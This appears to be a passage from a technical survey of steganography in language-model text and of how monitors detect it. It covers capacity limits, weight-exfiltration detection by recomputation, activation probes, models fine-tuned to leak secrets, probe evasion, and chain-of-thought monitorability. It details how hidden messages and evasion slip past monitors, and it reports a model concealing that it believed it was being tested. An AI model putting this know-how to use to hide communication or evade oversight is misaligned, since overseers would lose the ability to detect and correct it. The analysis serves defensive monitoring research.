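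A hidden message can also be garbled because the receiver sees letters and may divide them into tokens differently from the sender. Early remedies made the sender choose between reliability and secrecy. Several guaranteed correct reading but distorted the distribution, and others kept the distribution but allowed some errors. A 2025 method called SyncPool guarantees correct reading and keeps the distribution, but it needs more computation.

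### When the text does look stranger

Perplexity rises when an encoding forces unlikely words into a text. Yan and Murawaki give an example in which the next token is almost certain to be "coli", presumably after "E.". A crude scheme based on Huffman coding, which assigns every candidate a string of bits, still has to give "coli" at least one bit, so a random payload selects it only half the time. If the true probability of "coli" is 97% and three other tokens have 1% each, the average surprise at that point rises from 0.24 bits to 3.3. Schemes that edit an existing text have similar problems, and Yan and colleagues note that they lack security proofs and can be vulnerable to statistical detection.

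A monitor could also flag text for being unusually predictable. A sender who always chose the most likely word would write "tea" every time, with a perplexity of 2 instead of 3.4. Yan and Murawaki therefore warn that lower perplexity does not make a stegotext harder to detect.

In 2023, perplexity filters also caught the gibberish that early automated attacks added to prompts, but attackers then found fluent strings that passed.

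A sender may also have the wrong idea of what ordinary text looks like. Zero divergence means only that the stegotext matches the model's output, which may differ from the other text the monitor reads. If everyone else on a forum writes their own posts, output from GPT-2 will stand out with or without a payload. Yan and Murawaki express this with the triangle inequality, by which the distance between the stegotext and the real traffic is at most the distance from the model to the real traffic plus the distance the encoding adds. A perfect scheme removes only the second term. But if many harmless users post output from the same model, a monitor that flags that output will have a high false-positive rate.

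These schemes also assume that the sender controls how tokens are picked. A language model that hides messages in its own replies normally lacks that control, so its encodings may be much cruder, though they can still be hard to recognise. When Tailor and colleagues asked three smaller commercial models to hide messages in 7,200 replies, models acting as receivers recovered 4,821 of the messages. The researchers' checking program could not identify the encoding used in 946 of those.

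The monitor needs to know the ordinary distribution as well. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this is not feasible for the written reasoning of language models. Normal reasoning differs widely between models and training methods, so a baseline from one model may not suit another. They propose looking at what a message enables its receiver to do, which might expose a payload even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. If the sender is a model, a monitor might also look for traces in the model's internal activations, which Cachin's criterion does not cover.

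## Limits that do bind hidden messages

A sender who replaces a sampler's random bits with payload bits leaves no statistical trace, but can hide only as many bits as they replace. The randomness in ordinary text therefore limits how much anyone can hide in it undetectably. Senders who imitate ordinary text imperfectly can hide far less, and an operator who controls the random numbers can remove most of the remaining capacity.

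### The entropy limit

The entropy of a source is the average surprise of its output, which is 1.75 bits per word in the earlier drinks example. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that no sender can reliably convey a random payload with more entropy than the stegotext that carries it. The proof relies on Shannon's source coding theorem, under which nobody can compress random messages, on average, into fewer bits than their entropy. Suppose stegotexts had an entropy of 100 bits but always let the receiver recover a random 120-bit payload. Someone could then embed the payload in a stegotext and compress the stegotext to about 100 bits, which would contradict the theorem.

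In a zero-divergence scheme, stegotexts have the same entropy as ordinary texts, so the payload cannot exceed that entropy. A sender can hide more only by changing the distribution. The careless sender could hide 2 bits per word only because using all four words equally often raised the entropy from 1.75 bits to 2.

A text with only one acceptable wording cannot carry a hidden message. If someone asks for the capital of France in one word, the receiver can already predict "Paris" and so learns nothing from it, while any other reply stands out.

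The limit applies only to the text, so it does not cover signals such as when a reply arrives. It also concerns the payload's entropy, which may be much smaller than its apparent length. If the sender and receiver have already agreed on two detailed plans, one bit is enough to choose between them. A low limit therefore does little to stop a short but important message.

### Measured capacities

*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) describes a scheme that comes very close to the entropy limit. The sender and receiver keep a list of up to about a million candidate messages and use a shared key to draw a token for each one from the model's probabilities. The sender writes the token drawn for the true message, and the receiver strikes out every candidate with a different token. A token with probability 1/4 leaves about a quarter of the candidates, so it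 conveys 2 bits. Both sides then extend each surviving candidate with a 0 and with a 1 until the list is long enough again. If the model is certain of the next token, every candidate gets that token and the receiver can't strike out any.

Pang and Bai tested this on three models with about seven billion parameters each. The table shows the average entropy per token under ordinary sampling and the share of the text's total surprise that each scheme turned into payload.

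| Model | Entropy per token | Discop | Meteor | SparSamp | List decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.82 bits | 40% | 63% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen2 | 1.56 bits | 44% | 59% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama 3 | 0.62 bits | 48% | 54% | 93% | 99% |

With Llama 3, list decoding hid about 0.67 bits per token, so an 800-token reply could carry roughly 540 bits, or 67 bytes. Range coding hid 3.6 bits per token in tests with an older Llama model. The two tests used different prompts and settings, but Pang and Bai note that language models are often nearly certain of the next token, which limits any scheme.

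A sender who expects the monitor to edit the text has to accept a smaller payload, even if the monitor can't detect the hidden message. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme whose messages survive some inserted, deleted and substituted words. The scheme bases the payload per token on the surprise of the most likely token, which is 1 bit in the drinks example, and repeats the payload bits so that the receiver can correct errors.

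### The square-root law

Many senders do not know the exact distribution of ordinary material. For example, someone who hides a message by altering the pixels of a photograph has no complete model of what photographs look like. The amount these senders can safely hide grows only with the square root of the amount of material they send.

Suppose a sender uses an imperfect method on a fraction β of the tokens and leaves the rest ordinary. A shared key tells the receiver which tokens to read. Let P(x) be the ordinary probability of token x and R(x) its probability under the sender's method. The monitor then sees tokens with the probabilities

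Q(x) = P(x) + β( R(x) − P(x) )

For small u, ln(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2. Applying this to the divergence between P and Q gives

D(P‖Q) ≈ −β Σ( R(x) − P(x) ) + (β²/2) Σ( R(x) − P(x) )² / P(x)

The first sum is zero because P and R each add up to 1, so the tokens the sender uses too often are balanced by those it uses too rarely. The divergence per token is therefore about cβ², where c depends on how bad the imitation is. Halving the embedding rate cuts the divergence per token to about a quarter.

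If the tokens are independent, their divergences add up to ncβ² over n tokens. To keep this total at a fixed level T, the sender has to set β to √(T/(cn)), which leaves βn = √(Tn/c) tokens for the payload. If 1,000 bits are safe in 10,000 tokens, a text 100 times as long can safely hide only 10 times as many bits, so the safe rate falls from 0.1 bits per token to 0.01.

### From divergence to detection

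The previous section's limit on any monitor, √(0.35 × D), is Pinsker's inequality with divergence measured in bits. If the total divergence is T nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), the gap between a monitor's detection rate and its false-positive rate is at most √(T/2). At 0.02 nats, the gap is at most √0.01 = 0.1, so a monitor that flags 5% of ordinary texts can catch at most 15% of stegotexts.

The careless sender can use this to work out a safe payload. With the two-bit code, c is 0.1875, so a total of 0.02 nats allows about 33 coded words in 10,000, which carry 65 bits, or about 327 in 1,000,000, which carry 650 bits. An exact imitator could hide 1.75 million bits in the same 1,000,000 words.

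Pinsker's inequality only shows that small payloads are safe. Showing that larger ones are not requires a monitor that detects them, and counting words is enough. If the careless sender codes 10% of 10,000 words, "water" and "juice" appear about 250 more times than usual. The ordinary count has a standard deviation of 43, so the excess is nearly six standard deviations. At the same rate over 1,000,000 words, the excess is 58 standard deviations. The excess grows in proportion to n while the random variation grows only with √n, so the monitor eventually detects a sender who codes at any fixed rate.

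### Proofs and tests on images

The security researcher Ross Anderson suspected in 1996 that the rate at which messages can be safely hidden might fall towards zero as the monitor sees more material. Andrew Ker later proved a square-root law for batches of independent objects. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) gives a short proof for n independent bits. If the payload grows faster than √n, a monitor can make both its false alarms and its misses arbitrarily rare, while if it grows more slowly, the divergence between the distributions with and without a hidden message shrinks to zero.

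Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, by Filler, Ker and Fridrich, extends the law to sources in which each element depends on the one before it. The proof assumes that the sender alters each element independently of the others, and that any value can follow any other. It also assumes that the monitor knows the source's distribution exactly, but Filler notes that the law applies whenever the monitor can build a detector that works at all.

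In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested the law on images and found that results from four detection methods closely matched it. Filler reproduces a result for JPEG images. For each image size, the experimenters found the largest payload that kept the detector's error rate at a chosen level. That payload grew as the size to the power 0.53 or 0.54, depending on the level. A square root law would give an exponent of 0.5, and a constant rate would give 1. These tests cover only particular detectors, but their results agree with the proofs.

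A sender can do slightly better by also encoding information in the choice of which elements to change. Changing 100 of 10,000 bits can then convey about 800 bits, and changing 1,000 of 1,000,000 bits can convey about 11,400. The text is 100 times as long, but the payload is only about 14 times as large, compared with 10 times if the positions carry no information. The payload then grows as √n log n, still much more slowly than the text.

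The law also assumes that the monitor adds up the evidence from everything the sender writes. If the sender spreads 1,000,000 tokens over 100 accounts and the monitor judges each account separately, each account can carry 1,000 bits in its 10,000 tokens, for a total of 100,000 bits instead of 10,000.

### Why exact imitation escapes the law

If the sender's method reproduces the ordinary distribution exactly, c is zero and the payload can grow in proportion to the length of the text. The entropy limit still applies because it doesn't depend on errors in the imitation.

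For this reason, *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) warns that the square-root law does not hold in every reasonable model of steganography. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the exception to senders who can write the cover themselves instead of altering one they were given. The schemes in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* work even when the cover's probabilities are unknown, provided each letter depends on only a fixed number of earlier ones.

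*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that perfect schemes will probably never exist for complex material such as digital images, because nobody knows its exact distribution. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) likewise treats all practical schemes for digital media as imperfect. But if the sender hides messages in text from a language model, and the ordinary traffic comes from the same model, the sender can get the exact probabilities from it.

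The law still applies to a very good imitation, but it lets the sender hide much more. ADG, one of the near-perfect schemes in the previous section, has a divergence of 0.00016 bits per token and hides about 4.7 bits in each. A sender can use it on every token for about 180 tokens before the total divergence reaches 0.02 nats. In a million tokens, a sender could use it on roughly 13,000 and hide about 64,000 bits, nearly a hundred times as much as the careless sender.

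### Fixing the seed

An operator who runs the model can restrict the randomness in its replies. Rinberg and colleagues considered an attacker who has taken over a server running a language model and wants to smuggle out the model's weights in its replies. The server's random numbers come from a short seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should always give the same reply.

In this system, the operator logs the prompt, seed and reply, and a separate trusted server checks a random sample by running the model once over each finished reply. This pass gives the model's probabilities at every position and takes a fraction of the compute needed to generate the reply. If 1% of replies carry a payload, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

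Recomputation can expose even a zero-divergence sender. If the logged random draws select "coffee" but the server wrote "tea", the monitor can detect the mismatch even though "tea" looks ordinary. To a monitor that knows the seed, an honest reply has no entropy, so it cannot carry a payload.

In practice, some room remains because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies in a tree. The tree branched at about 5% of its points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on hardware they controlled.

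### How much can still leak

The trusted server therefore estimates the probability that numerical noise would have led an honest sampler to the observed token. It accepts likely tokens as safe and labels unlikely ones "suspicious" if they are among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" otherwise.

Rinberg and colleagues measured the leakage by counting how many tokens the monitor would accept at each position, rather than by relying on failed attacks. If it would accept two, the attacker can convey at most one bit there, whatever code they use. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the monitor left the attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. Stealing a terabyte of weights through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

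That slowdown is relative to an attacker who can fill the replies with stolen data. The baseline appears to be about 16 bits per token, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. The models Pang and Bai tested had between 0.6 and 1.6 bits of entropy per token, so an attacker who was already disguising the data would be slowed by a factor of perhaps 8 to 20. The true factor may be higher because the count of accepted tokens is an upper bound on the leakage.

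The false-positive rate is unclear. The paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The rate is per token, so in honest replies of 500 tokens, the first figure would allow up to five false flags per reply, while the second would mean about one false flag in every 20 replies.

The measurements used 500 ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties. They also prove general bounds for a simplified model in which 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. One bound gives just over 0.02 bits per token. Another, which they present as tighter, gives 0.86 bits with the same numbers, so its formula is probably wrong. The formula seems to treat a token that is random 98% of the time as one that is wrong 98% of the time. That would explain the high figure, because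 a signal that is nearly always wrong is almost as informative as one that is nearly always right. The 0.5% figure does not depend on this formula.

The approach assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the logs or the trusted server, predict which replies the server will check, or signal through timing. The attacker also must not control the seed, or they could choose one for which the honest reply carries the bits they want to send.

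### Telling an attack from noise

Rinberg and colleagues let operators decide how to combine scores across many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how much this choice matters. On four open models, between 0.40% and 1.75% of honest tokens failed to match when recomputed, and between 41% and 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch. An alarm triggered by the first "dangerous" token flagged nearly every stream of 250 honest replies. It never caught an attacker who did not know the seed, because that attacker's tokens were only classed as "suspicious".

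Noise mostly affects near-ties, so their own test looks for replies with a mismatch where the winning token had a clear lead, and compares how often these occur with the rate in honest traffic. The evidence starts at 1 and changes after every reply. Suppose 10% of honest replies contain such a mismatch. The test might multiply the evidence by 5.5 after a reply with one and by 0.5 after a reply without. In honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow.

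The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200. If the average factor is at most 1, the chance that it ever goes off is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest rate gives an overall false-alarm limit of 1%. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate that rate.

The test caught every stream from attackers who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict their changes to near-ties, where noise hid them. The table shows the highest leakage rate tested for these attackers.

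| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Leakage in bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

Hidden messages were hardest to detect on the two models with the noisiest arithmetic. At the lowest rates tested, between 0.007 and 0.010 bits per token, the test caught almost nothing on any model. Such low rates are slow for stealing weights, but not for smaller secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens each.

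More data would eventually expose an attacker who imitates the noise imperfectly, as the square-root law predicts. If the attacker matched the noise exactly, no way of combining replies would expose them, and only the entropy of the noise would limit the leak. Operators can reduce that entropy by having the server settle near-ties with a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, as Rinberg and colleagues suggest.

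### When the model is the sender

Recomputation checks whether a reply came from the logged model, but not what that model was trained to do. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme gives no protection if revealing the weights is part of the model's intended behaviour. Suppose someone trains a model to begin its replies with "Sure" when a confidential file in its prompt contains a certain name, and with "Certainly" otherwise. The trusted server runs the same model on the same file and gets the same word, so every token matches.

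This channel still works with a fixed seed, because fixing the seed removes the sampler's randomness but leaves the receiver uncertain about the file. A monitor could detect the signal only by comparing the text with what the model would have written without the hidden code. The trusted copy cannot provide that comparison because it has learned the same code.

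## Activation monitors and the cost to task performance

Running a trusted copy of a model cannot expose a code that the model has learned, but a monitor can also read the model's activations as it writes. Activations are the numbers, usually thousands of them, that each layer of a language model produces for every token. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities of the next token.

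The usual monitor of this kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard method, which is to record one layer's activations on labelled texts and fit a logistic regression to them. Like the linear digit classifier, the probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which are activations instead of pixels, and it flags the text if the sum is above a threshold.

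Activation monitors are appealing partly because of a supposed trade-off between evading them and performing well. According to this argument, a model can write innocent-sounding text whatever it is doing, but it needs its internal state to do the task, so it can't disguise that state without performing worse.

### Whatever shapes the output

The best argument for this trade-off uses a textbook theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let X be something the monitor's designer wants to know, A the activations and Y the next token. If X can influence Y only through A, then

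I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; A)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information about X but cannot create any.

The condition holds if A is the last layer's activations, because the token depends only on them and the sampler's random draw. It also holds for an earlier layer if A includes that layer's activations for all the tokens so far. The same reasoning applies to each later token, given the text before it.

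Suppose a model opens its replies with "Sure" if a confidential file contains a certain name and with "Certainly" otherwise. Half of all files contain the name, and the model picks the right word 90% of the time in both cases. Someone who knows the code can then tell from the word whether the name is there with 90% accuracy, so the word carries 0.53 bits of information about the name. The activations must carry at least as much, and some decoder can use them to guess at least as accurately, for example by working out the word and then applying the code.

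No training can get around this, because the theorem applies to every way of arranging the computation. The rest of the network could serve as a practical decoder, since it already turns the activations into the output.

But the theorem only covers information that affects the output. On files without the name, a model with a hidden trigger might behave exactly as a harmless model would, in which case its activations need not reveal the trigger. Finding the name in a model's activations also doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a harmless model that has read the file may carry the name too, so that it can answer questions about the file. A monitor that flagged every trace of the name would have a very high false-positive rate.

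### A fixed probe may read something else

The theorem guarantees that some decoder exists, but a monitor is usually one particular probe that somebody trained earlier and then left alone.

Suppose a model has two activations, a₁ and a₂, each between 0 and 1, and its score on a harmful task is 90a₁ + 10a₂. A probe is trained on examples in which both activations are 1 in every harmful case and 0 in every harmless one. Because the two activations match in every example, the probe gives them equal weight, and it flags any case where 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ is above 0.6.

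The usual harmful case, (1, 1), gets a task score of 100, and the probe flags it. The case (1, 0.2) has a probe score of exactly 0.6, so it passes, and its task score is 92. No passing case can have a higher task score, which follows from the same kind of weighted sum used in the earlier linear examples. Multiplying the probe's limit by 20 gives 10a₁ + 10a₂ ≤ 12, and adding 80a₁ ≤ 80 gives 90a₁ + 10a₂ ≤ 92. The smallest possible loss in task score from evading the probe is therefore 8 points.

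How much evasion lowers task performance depends on how much the probe reads the same features that the task uses. If the task used only a₁, (1, 0) would pass the probe with no loss in task performance. If the probe instead read 0.9a₁ + 0.1a₂, the same combination as the task, no case could pass with a task score above 60.

At the very end of a network, a probe and the task can depend on entirely the same features. A probe there could read exactly the numbers that make the model write a certain word, so the model could not write the word without triggering the probe. But a monitor that reads the text would also catch the word. Activation monitors are most valuable for detecting things a model does not write down, and in those cases it is much harder to show that the probe and the task depend on the same features.

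A defender could retrain the probe whenever the model changes, which would bring the probe closer to the decoder in the theorem. But retraining requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, and these are hard to collect when the model evades the old probe.

Probes can also miss information in activations that nobody has tried to disguise. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research review, Google DeepMind found that a standard probe missed 99% of attacks in texts much longer than its training examples. A redesigned probe missed 3% without any training on long texts, so the activations contained the information and the first probe failed to decode it.

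### Probes on models that pass on secrets

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, by Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, tested probes on models the researchers had fine-tuned to leak secrets. Each prompt contained a four-letter secret, and the model hid it as 32 bits in a fluent reply.

The paper argues that monitors which read only the text are of little use here. Any fine-tuning changes a model's output, and a hidden message need not change it much more. One of the supporting theorems concerns perplexity, the measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Suppose each token has to send one of n equally likely signals, so that it carries log₂ n bits. The perplexity is then at least

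2^((n−1)/n)

This is 1.41 at one bit per token, and it stays below 2 however many bits each token carries.

Perplexity here measures how well the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's most likely token. One time in n, that token already carries the right signal, so the fine-tuned model can give it a probability of 1, for a surprisal of 0 bits. Otherwise, some other token must be at least as likely, so the original model's top token gets a probability of at most 1/2, for a surprisal of at least 1 bit. The average surprisal is therefore at least (n−1)/n bits, and the perplexity is at least 2^((n−1)/n).

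The text may still look unusual. The formula gives only a minimum, so the actual perplexity may be much higher, and it leaves out how unlikely the fine-tuned model's tokens are under the original model. The entropy limit on hidden messages gives a very different result. Text that reliably carries ten random bits per token must have an entropy of at least ten bits per token. Its average surprise under any model without access to those bits is at least as high, which means a perplexity of at least 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

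The paper's calculation of the minimum divergence for a ten-bit token, which gives only 0.026 nats, has a similar problem. It is based on the assumption that the token needed is always the original model's second choice, with a probability of 0.3, but this can be true for only one of the 1,024 signals.

The experiments are better evidence, but they tested hiding only one bit per token. At that rate, most of the models stayed coherent, though one fully retrained model wrote noticeably worse text. Westphal and colleagues judged the increases in perplexity and divergence to be within the normal range for heavy fine-tuning.

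The researchers recorded activations while the models answered kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training, then fitted probes to predict each hidden bit. In most cases, probes on the last layer predicted 95% to 100% of the bits correctly in the fine-tuned models and about 60% in the original ones. The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 33%. The original models are a useful baseline because they were given the same secrets but had not been trained to pass them on.

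Predicting the bits requires knowing the code. Probes trained to recover the secret directly, without the code, also did better on most of the fine-tuned models, though by a smaller margin.

The data-processing argument predicts roughly this result. On familiar kinds of prompts, receivers recovered all 32 bits from the tokens generated by the eight-billion-parameter models 17% to 78% of the time. If errors on different bits are independent, that requires 95% to 99% accuracy per bit. The activations that produced those tokens must allow at least the same accuracy.

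However, Westphal and colleagues fitted each probe to the finished model's activations, using the true bits or secrets as labels, and never trained a model against a probe. They acknowledge that future training methods may avoid detection by linear probes. Their results are good evidence that a suitable decoder exists, but don't show whether a fixed probe would still work on a model trained to evade it.

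### Moving a score on request

A model might also be able to shift its activations when a prompt asks it to, without special training. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, using a method adapted from neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it.

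In the first experiment, a model wrote a sentence, saw a score computed from its activations on that sentence, and tried to raise or lower the score with the next one. After 20 turns, one model had moved its scores by 24 points and another by 11, on a scale where 100 points covered nearly the whole normal range. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts when writing sentences for those models to process. At least part of the effect therefore came from learning which sentences raised or lowered the score, which doesn't require control over one's own activations.

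The researchers then inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn, so the model wrote nothing and could only change how it processed the words. They ran this test on ten open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, using 40 sentences, 30 turns and 42 scores. A few scores tracked a concept such as sentiment, but most had no obvious link to the meaning of the text.

Scores can drift just because a conversation gets longer. To correct for this, Baldelli and colleagues also ran sessions in which the model saw random scores, and subtracted the drift in those sessions. They then compared how far the real scores moved when the model was told to raise them and when it was told to lower them.

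Only three of the ten models showed a measurable effect. By the last turn, the gap between the two instructions was 0.4 points for Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. For the other seven models, it was within 0.2 points of zero. Telling the models how the researchers computed the score made no difference to the two Qwen models, but Gemma showed an effect at the last turn only when it had this information.

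Eight of the models were also tested with probes for six concepts, including deceptiveness and immoral actions, on sentences that the probes flagged. Averaged over the six probes, no model lowered its score as instructed. Only Qwen3.5-27B responded in the right direction, by about one point, and it did so by raising the score. Letting the models reason in writing before the fixed sentence made the results noisier but had no lasting effect.

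This is reassuring about models of this size without training for the task, but it isn't evidence of a trade-off. In the fixed-sentence tests the model wrote nothing, so its performance could not suffer. The models failed because they had little control over their activations, and the experiment could not show whether using such control would reduce a model's task performance. Baldelli and colleagues do not rule out that more capable models have more control.

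They also found that the probes' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. This weakness is unrelated to evasion, but it means that a monitor with a fixed threshold might flag a sentence early in a conversation and accept it later, or the reverse.

### What a loss of performance measures

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that probes can be evaded, but that evasion reduced performance on writing SQL, a language for querying databases.

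A loss like this, measured for one method on one task, puts an upper bound on the smallest loss needed to evade the monitor, just as a successful attack on an image classifier puts an upper bound on the smallest change that works. In the example with two activations, an evader who lowers both to 0.6 passes the probe with a task score of 60. An experimenter who tried only that would report a loss of 40 points, five times the true minimum.

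Deleting a feature can exaggerate the performance loss even more. One way to test whether a model needs the information a probe reads is to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether performance falls. In the example, this turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the task score drops from 100 to zero. If the model works just as well after the deletion and the probe no longer flags it, evading the probe doesn't require worse performance. If the model works worse, a less drastic change might still evade the probe with a smaller loss.

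Westphal and colleagues' experiments show how much a measured loss in performance can depend on the method. They tested their fine-tuned models on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, then repeated the fine-tuning with a different mix of training data. The models were trained to carry hidden messages, not to evade a probe, but measurements of the loss from evading a probe call for the same caution about method. The table gives the average loss across the four codes they tried.

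| Model | Fine-tuning | Loss with the original data | Loss with the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Small set of added weights | 14 points | 5 points |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | All weights | 17 points | 8 points |
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | Small set of added weights | 15 points | 4 points |
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | All weights | 32 points | 23 points |

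The hidden messages got through about as often as before, so at least half of the original loss was unnecessary for three of the four models. Nobody has shown that the remaining losses are unavoidable. Bit probes on the last layer still had at least 96% accuracy in 15 of 16 cases.

How much performance a model loses by evading a monitor also depends on the task. An easy task may leave a model with many activations it does not need, so it can disguise some of them with no measurable loss. A larger model might have more of these spare activations on the same task. A loss on SQL is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a different model would lose on a different task.

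To prove that evading the monitor must reduce task performance by some minimum amount, someone would need an argument that covers every set of activations that passes the monitor, as the weighted sum does for two numbers. Exact verifiers can do this for small image classifiers, but those networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

### Activation monitors in use

Companies already use probes, largely because reading activations the model has computed anyway adds very little work. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more computation. Anthropic's system sends about 5.5% of traffic to this second stage, refuses 0.05% of production traffic, and needs about a fortieth of the computation of the company's full classifier.

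Anthropic also found that its probe and a separate classifier make somewhat different mistakes, so the two together stop more attacks than either alone. This supports combining them, but it doesn't show that evading one trips the other. Both companies designed these systems to catch people who misuse a model, so we can learn little from their results about a model that learned to evade probes during training.

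OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models. Activation probes form "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and human responders.

Some newer tools are less tied to a single concept. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to preserve whatever information helps, even if no one thought to look for it. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

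This is closer to a general decoder than a fixed probe is, but the data-processing inequality limits monitors too. A description cannot contain more information about the model's state than the activation does, and it may leave out the detail that matters. An imperfect reconstruction of the activation from the description suggests that some information was lost.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood". Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless made monitoring a priority, partly out of concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as more of their thinking happens internally (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet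 consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

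## Tasks that cannot be done without written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, so a monitor can sometimes read this text instead of decoding activations. Some researchers think that if a task is hard enough to require reasoning in text, a model must trade off hiding its plans against doing the task well, because it will fail at the task if it keeps those plans out of the text.

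### Why depth pushes reasoning into text

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, writes one token at a time, making one pass through a fixed number of layers for each. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for the current token and all earlier ones. Information moves up through the layers and forward along the text, but never back down to a lower layer. A chain of dependent steps inside the activations therefore can't go through more layers than the model has, however long the text gets. To continue the chain, the model has to write a result as a token, which the next pass reads in at the bottom layer.

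Suppose a prompt lists 20 numbered cards in order, and each card names a lower-numbered one. Card 20 names card 17, and the chain continues through 15, 11, 10, 8, 5, 4 and 2. The task is to find the card eight steps after card 20, which is card 2. If the model has four layers and looks up one card in each, a single pass gets only as far as card 10. The model can write "10" and reach card 2 on the next pass, but a monitor then sees the halfway point.

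A better method needs no text, because the model can work on all the cards at once. In the first layer, it combines each card's pointer with the pointer on the card it points to, to find the card two steps ahead. The second layer does the same with these two-step pointers to reach four steps ahead, and the third reaches eight. The entry for card 20 changes from 17 to 15, then to 10, then to 2. The fourth layer copies this answer to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its reply.

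With this method, 21 layers could in principle follow a chain of about a million steps. An experimenter who knew only the one-card-per-layer method would wrongly conclude that a four-layer model has to write out some of its steps to follow any chain of more than four.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The doubling method needs another layer each time the chain doubles in length, so any fixed number of layers is too few for some chains. To find out whether any other method could do better, theorists study how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the input length, n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length. The circuits may get wider as n grows, but not exponentially.

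*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates the number of tokens a model writes before answering to the problems it can solve.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do |
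| Proportional to n² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Such a machine can, for example, track the order of five cups as someone swaps them. Circuits can do this if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, which puts the problem in a class called NC¹. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as a widely believed conjecture. If it is true, no transformer that answers immediately can track the cups through every possible sequence of swaps.

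A short chain of thought adds little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of tokens would help with, and *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) reports that under some assumptions a chain of that length adds no power.

The upper limits in the table assume that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs that extra tokens help need more assumptions, including an idealised form of attention that averages over selected tokens and ignores the rest. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

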